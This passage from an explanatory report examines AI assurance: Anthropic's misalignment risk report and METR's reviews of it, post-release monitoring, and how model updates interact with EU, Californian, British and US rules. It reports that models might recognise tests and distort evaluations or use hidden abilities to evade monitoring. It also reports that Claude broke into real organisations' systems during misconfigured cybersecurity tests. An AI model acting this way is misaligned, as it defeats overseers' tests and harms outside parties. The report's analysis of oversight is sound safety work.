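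This layout lets a critic challenge a specific step in the argument. Someone who knows that the emergency department keeps separate records can reject the third step without disputing the arithmetic. The layout also brings together work that organisations tend to separate. Kapusta and colleagues describe a safety board that approves a robot's mechanical parts without realising that a doctored sensor signal could make the robot move dangerously.

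The method can't make weak evidence strong, and a developer with a product to sell can produce a tidy argument for almost any conclusion. It works best when someone other than the developer looks for flaws in the argument.

### An argument for a frontier model

The August 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues in eight claims that the risk from misalignment is low. Most of the argument depends on three ideas: the models probably lack strong abilities that they could hide from testers, severe undetected misalignment is unlikely, and safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access will probably prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned.

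The last of these is weakest in the most important case, misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it, so the argument relies heavily on such misalignment being "very unlikely". Anthropic supports that claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of how they behave. It judges that each line, taken alone, supports rating severe misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

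Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are sufficiently independent, as redundant parts must be. Here they may share a weakness, because a model that can tell when someone is testing it could distort both the behavioural tests and the experience with its predecessors. Hidden abilities could also help a model evade monitoring. Anthropic lists both possibilities among the limitations of its assessment.

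In October 2026, the evaluation group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) reviewed this part of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

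Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Their verdict means that the risk can be acceptable even though the developer has not shown it to be. METR (2026) had made the same distinction in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The staff survey supporting the claim was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the evidence inadequate but still accepted the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field in the meantime. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model already in use,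 but it comes too late to inform the decision to release one.

An argument that relies on a model's limited ability also gets weaker as models get stronger. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed other information to reach that view.

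Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can also be a matter of judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which was meant to replace an uncertain estimate of risk.

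Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for that assessment, which should have made the conclusions better informed but also made them harder for anyone else to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check them against the redacted evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

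### Watching the system after release

Since no test before release covers everything, Kapusta and colleagues make any declaration of assurance conditional on continued oversight. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) report a stronger view held by some researchers, that proof at the design stage is intractable for complex, highly automated systems and that software must check these systems while they run. Chance and colleagues add that designing the check is an unsolved problem, because it needs a way to determine what the correct behaviour would have been.

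For the hospital, monitoring is fairly simple. Staff can count doses and test some patients' blood, and the results add to the evidence from the trial. To calculate an overdose rate, they need the number of doses as well as the number of overdoses. Pan and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates from collections of AI incidents because nobody recorded how much people used the systems.

Searching for misconduct by AI agents is harder. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems. The test environment should have had no internet access, but someone had configured it wrongly. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

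Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

Using 481 million as n in the 3/n rule would be wrong, because most of those transcripts probably contained no opportunity for a break-in and nobody knows what share of misconduct the search would detect. The search found the four known cases again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. Claude was also reviewing the conduct of Claude models, so the reviewer and the agent may share blind spots.

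Monitoring can reveal a rising rate of small failures in time to act, but it protects much less against a single, irreversible catastrophe. A developer who expects to learn from experience should therefore first show that the early failures will be small.

### How an update cancels the evidence

If test results hold only for the exact configuration tested, as Pan and colleagues argue, every update restarts the count of clean trials. If the vendor updates the dosing assistant every two weeks, the hospital gives only about 3,850 doses with each version. Even if all are clean, they support a limit of about one in 1,300, so the hospital could never show that any version met its limit of one in 10,000.

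A hundred hospitals using the same version could show within days that the threshold has been met by pooling their records. But the pooled figure would be an average across hospitals, so it might hide one whose records were badly connected.

Waymo's total has a similar weakness, because its software and service areas changed as the miles accumulated. The 271 million miles are good evidence that the company usually releases safe versions, but weaker evidence that the latest one is safe. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, they would have about one serious crash in the first 5 million miles, too few to stand out. Less severe crashes and near misses would reveal the problem sooner.

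Developers can keep some old evidence if they show that a change doesn't affect it. If the vendor retrains the language model but doesn't change the monitor or the patient records, the proof that the monitor adds up doses correctly still holds. Earlier observations of nurses may no longer apply, since nurses might trust a more fluent assistant more. The effects of a change inside the model are the hardest to limit, because retraining it to write more clearly can alter its answers on any subject.

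A developer can also try to cover future versions in advance. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to later models within a specified scope. The developer then doesn't have to repeat the whole argument after a minor change. But the scope has to be defined by things testers can check in the new model, such as its score on a test of hacking ability, and the developer has to set it before it has a new model it wants to release.

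## Which units and thresholds do current rules use?

A developer who wants to keep relying on old evidence after an update also has to know what the law counts as the same system. Current rules differ on this because they attach duties to different units.

| Rules | Main unit | Threshold | Who sets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An AI system with a stated purpose | The remaining risk must be "acceptable" | The company selling the system, subject to checks |
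| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model | 10²⁵ training operations for extra duties, then criteria for acceptable risk | The EU sets the first and the company the second |
| AI companies' own frameworks | The model, then the model with its safeguards | Mostly capability thresholds | The company |
| British law on self-driving vehicles | The vehicle, in stated places and conditions | As safe as careful and competent human drivers | Parliament and the government |
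| US directive on autonomous weapons | The weapon system and its operators | "Appropriate" human judgment | The Department of Defense |

Only the training-compute figure is a number, and it measures neither harm nor predictability.

### The EU AI Act: systems and safety components

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets separate duties for systems and models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose model as one that can do many different tasks and fit into many products.

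The Act has no category for agents. In its FAQ, the European Commission says an agent will usually count as an AI system because it has an interface, which a bare model lacks. A model's autonomy and the tools it uses can also affect how the law classifies it.

The Act's strictest duties for systems apply to those it calls high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are a "safety component" of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as a lift or a medical device, or are themselves such a product.

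The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of "safety component" in July 2026 because the old one risked treating too many systems as high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider, the company that puts it on the market, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features for comfort or efficiency alone don't count. The enacted text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers any component whose failure would endanger health or safety. Software that makes a lift ride smoother is therefore a safety component if a fault in it could injure a passenger, even if its provider markets it only as a comfort feature.

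The European Commission's *Article 9* sets the threshold for high-risk systems by requiring that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, be "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who judges or give a number. In practice the provider judges first. The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but it chooses those metrics and thresholds itself. The vendor of the hospital's dosing assistant could set the threshold at one unflagged overdose per 10,000 doses or one per 1,000, and would have to defend its choice only if an assessor or regulator challenged it.

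An earlier draft of the Act would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. The final text requires them to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and allows the remaining risk if it is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues point out that the Act's categories, such as "high-risk", are not risk thresholds either, because the Act doesn't define them by likelihood and severity.

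Article 9 also limits the risks the provider must consider to those it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. This is close to drawing the boundary around what an accountable party controls. That boundary includes a warning that the assistant's dose total may be incomplete, but not the hospital's staffing budget.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The July amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

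The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main rules. An AI safety guard on the workshop's hydraulic press will instead fall under the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation by August 2028.

### The EU AI Act: general-purpose models

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. A systemic risk is one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them.

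Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates that number as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and falls just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and falls above it.

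A model does not suddenly become dangerous when its training compute crosses the threshold. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but companies can measure it easily and forecast it before training ends. They recommend using it only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer examination. The Act mostly uses it this way, since crossing the threshold imposes duties rather than a ban. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves.

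The next threshold comes from a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Companies that sign it commit to specifying criteria for acceptable systemic risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead with a model, so each company sets its own threshold. According to the preamble to the July amendment, following such a code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, though providers can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

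### Uses that nobody planned

A system's classification often depends on its intended purpose, which works badly for general-purpose tools. Schnurr (2026) gives several examples in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. If a company uses a general-purpose system to build a tool for ranking job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If it gives all its staff a general assistant, and personnel staff start using it to compare candidates, the company's position is much less clear.

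An agent's purpose could change without anyone choosing the change. For example, an agent connected to a company's files could start doing work that contributes to hiring decisions, although nobody deployed it for that. Schnurr argues that the rule on changes of purpose doesn't suit a system whose real purpose emerges from its own behaviour. A strict reading would make thousands of ordinary employers providers of high-risk systems, while a loose one would leave nobody responsible for the agent's use in hiring.

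### What the AI companies promise

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from "a model or system" would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues note that the companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The promise therefore left open both the unit and the kind of threshold.

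OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework starts by assessing a model's capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The company then assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for it.

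The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public. For some capabilities, such as speeding up AI research, it also does this review before large internal deployments. The capability threshold applies to the model, but the safety case also covers the model's safeguards.

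Anthropic also uses capability thresholds, such as its early warning for automated research, but its 2026 risk reports directly assess the risk its models pose with safeguards in place. The reports express that risk as a verbal rating such as "low", so two readers may disagree about whether a given probability counts as "low".

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish frameworks of this kind. The Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and developers of such models must publish a framework if their yearly revenues exceed 500 million dollars. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from January 2027, takes a similar approach.

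The Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than a billion dollars in damage. It sets no minimum probability. Each developer writes its own capability thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework.

The law also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. If an error in a shared model caused one fatal overdose in each of 100 hospitals, the deaths would probably not qualify. The companies' frameworks probably wouldn't cover the error either, because their thresholds concern dangerous abilities rather than mistakes in calculating doses.

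### Self-driving vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies its test to a whole vehicle with its self-driving features, in the places and conditions for which the government authorises those features. The government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer overall than they would be without those vehicles.

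Neither standard sets a numerical threshold. The first is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Crash statistics like Waymo's compare a company's cars with average drivers, so a company would have to adjust them before using them to meet this standard. The second standard covers traffic as a whole, so it could apply when two manufacturers' swerving rules are each safe alone but dangerous together.

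The Act also requires each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer, with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard. This entity answers to the regulator even if a sensor supplier and a software company blame each other. For a vehicle with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator has further duties, such as dealing with breakdowns. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

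International rules are more specific about particular manoeuvres. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically, describes when a car must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in ahead of it. Provided the other vehicle was visible for long enough, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is how much faster the car is travelling than the other vehicle, in metres per second. The 6 stands for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 for a short delay before full braking. At a difference of 10 metres per second the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of nearly 12 metres. A tester can check this on a track in an afternoon.

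The formula sets a threshold for performance in one situation and doesn't limit how often the car may crash. A UN regulation drafted for a vote in June 2026 covers automated driving in general. It relies more on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in use.

### Autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and some weapons that need more human input. These weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The unit of evaluation is wider than the weapon itself, because the directive also covers training, doctrine and procedures. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the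 field.

To address predictability, the directive requires that weapons "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. "Reliable" is one of the department's principles for AI, and means that a capability has well-defined uses and that testing covers its safety and effectiveness within them. Developers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures. None of these requirements specifies a failure rate, so the officials who review a weapon decide how much evidence is enough.

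Software that only recommends targets to a headquarters is probably not a weapon system under the directive, even if officers approve nearly all its recommendations. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber weapons. Other military rules apply in both cases, but the directive's review does not.

The most influential international proposal on predictability comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which in 2021 called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The ban would make unpredictability itself a reason to prohibit a weapon, but "sufficiently" has the same weakness here as in the hospital's contract.

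States have not agreed to such a rule. In November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and reportedly also to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both disappeared from the text.

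The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain unsettled, so they have not committed to any standard of predictability or reliability, numerical or otherwise. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The existing laws of war, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks, still apply to these weapons.

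### One update to a shared model

Suppose a company retrains its general-purpose model to write more clearly and withdraws the old version. The model exceeds both the EU's and California's compute thresholds. It runs in a dosing assistant at a French hospital, a driverless taxi in London that uses it to interpret unusual road signs, and an American military drone that uses it to help identify targets. The table assumes that all the rules described above are in force.

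| Who | What they must re-evaluate |
| --- | --- |
| The model's maker | The model's systemic risks under EU law, and its catastrophic risks in California if the new version is "substantially modified" |
| The dosing assistant's vendor | Whether the change is a "substantial modification", and if so, the whole assistant |
| The French hospital | Nothing in advance, though it must monitor the assistant in use |
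| The taxi's authorised self-driving entity | Whether the vehicle still meets the self-driving standard |
| The US military | The weapon system, including whether its critical safety features still work |

The maker may not need an outside evaluator. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code must normally let independent experts evaluate a model, but can claim an exemption if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. That comparison is based partly on similar benchmark scores, which could easily miss a change that matters only on the ward, such as a new tendency to round doses up.

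The vendor's duty depends on what it wrote before the first sale. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen in that assessment and either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the vendor planned for new versions of the model and specified the tests they must pass, it can run those tests without needing a new assessment. If it planned nothing and the assistant's accuracy shifts enough to affect compliance, the system needs a new assessment.

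Schnurr observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad plan saves work later, but if its tests are weak, it also lets through the updates that most need reassessment.

The vendor depends on the maker for information. The July amendment requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply, and adds fines for breaking this rule. The vendor would be wise to ask for advance notice of updates, because it can't test a model that changes without warning.

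In December 2026, however, the vendor has no such duties under the AI Act, only those under existing medical device law. Even after August 2028, an assistant already on the market will stay exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives the vendor a reason to launch early and call later updates minor. Replacing the model could bring the assistant under the Act if that counts as a significant design change.

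The hardest case is an update that affects a product nobody has changed. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a later one uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Because the vendor declared the change in advance, it is probably not a substantial modification.

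Suppose the alarm system treats anyone with a risk above 20 per cent as high-risk, and an update lowers one patient's estimate from 22 to 18 per cent. The new estimate may be more accurate, but the alarm system's vendor chose the 20 per cent cut-off to fit the old estimates. The patient now gets a looser alarm setting, and nurses may learn too late that she is getting worse.

Neither vendor has to repeat its conformity assessment. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems, so one of the vendors may eventually discover the problem. Only the hospital can see all four systems working together, but the Act does not require it to test them together before the update arrives.
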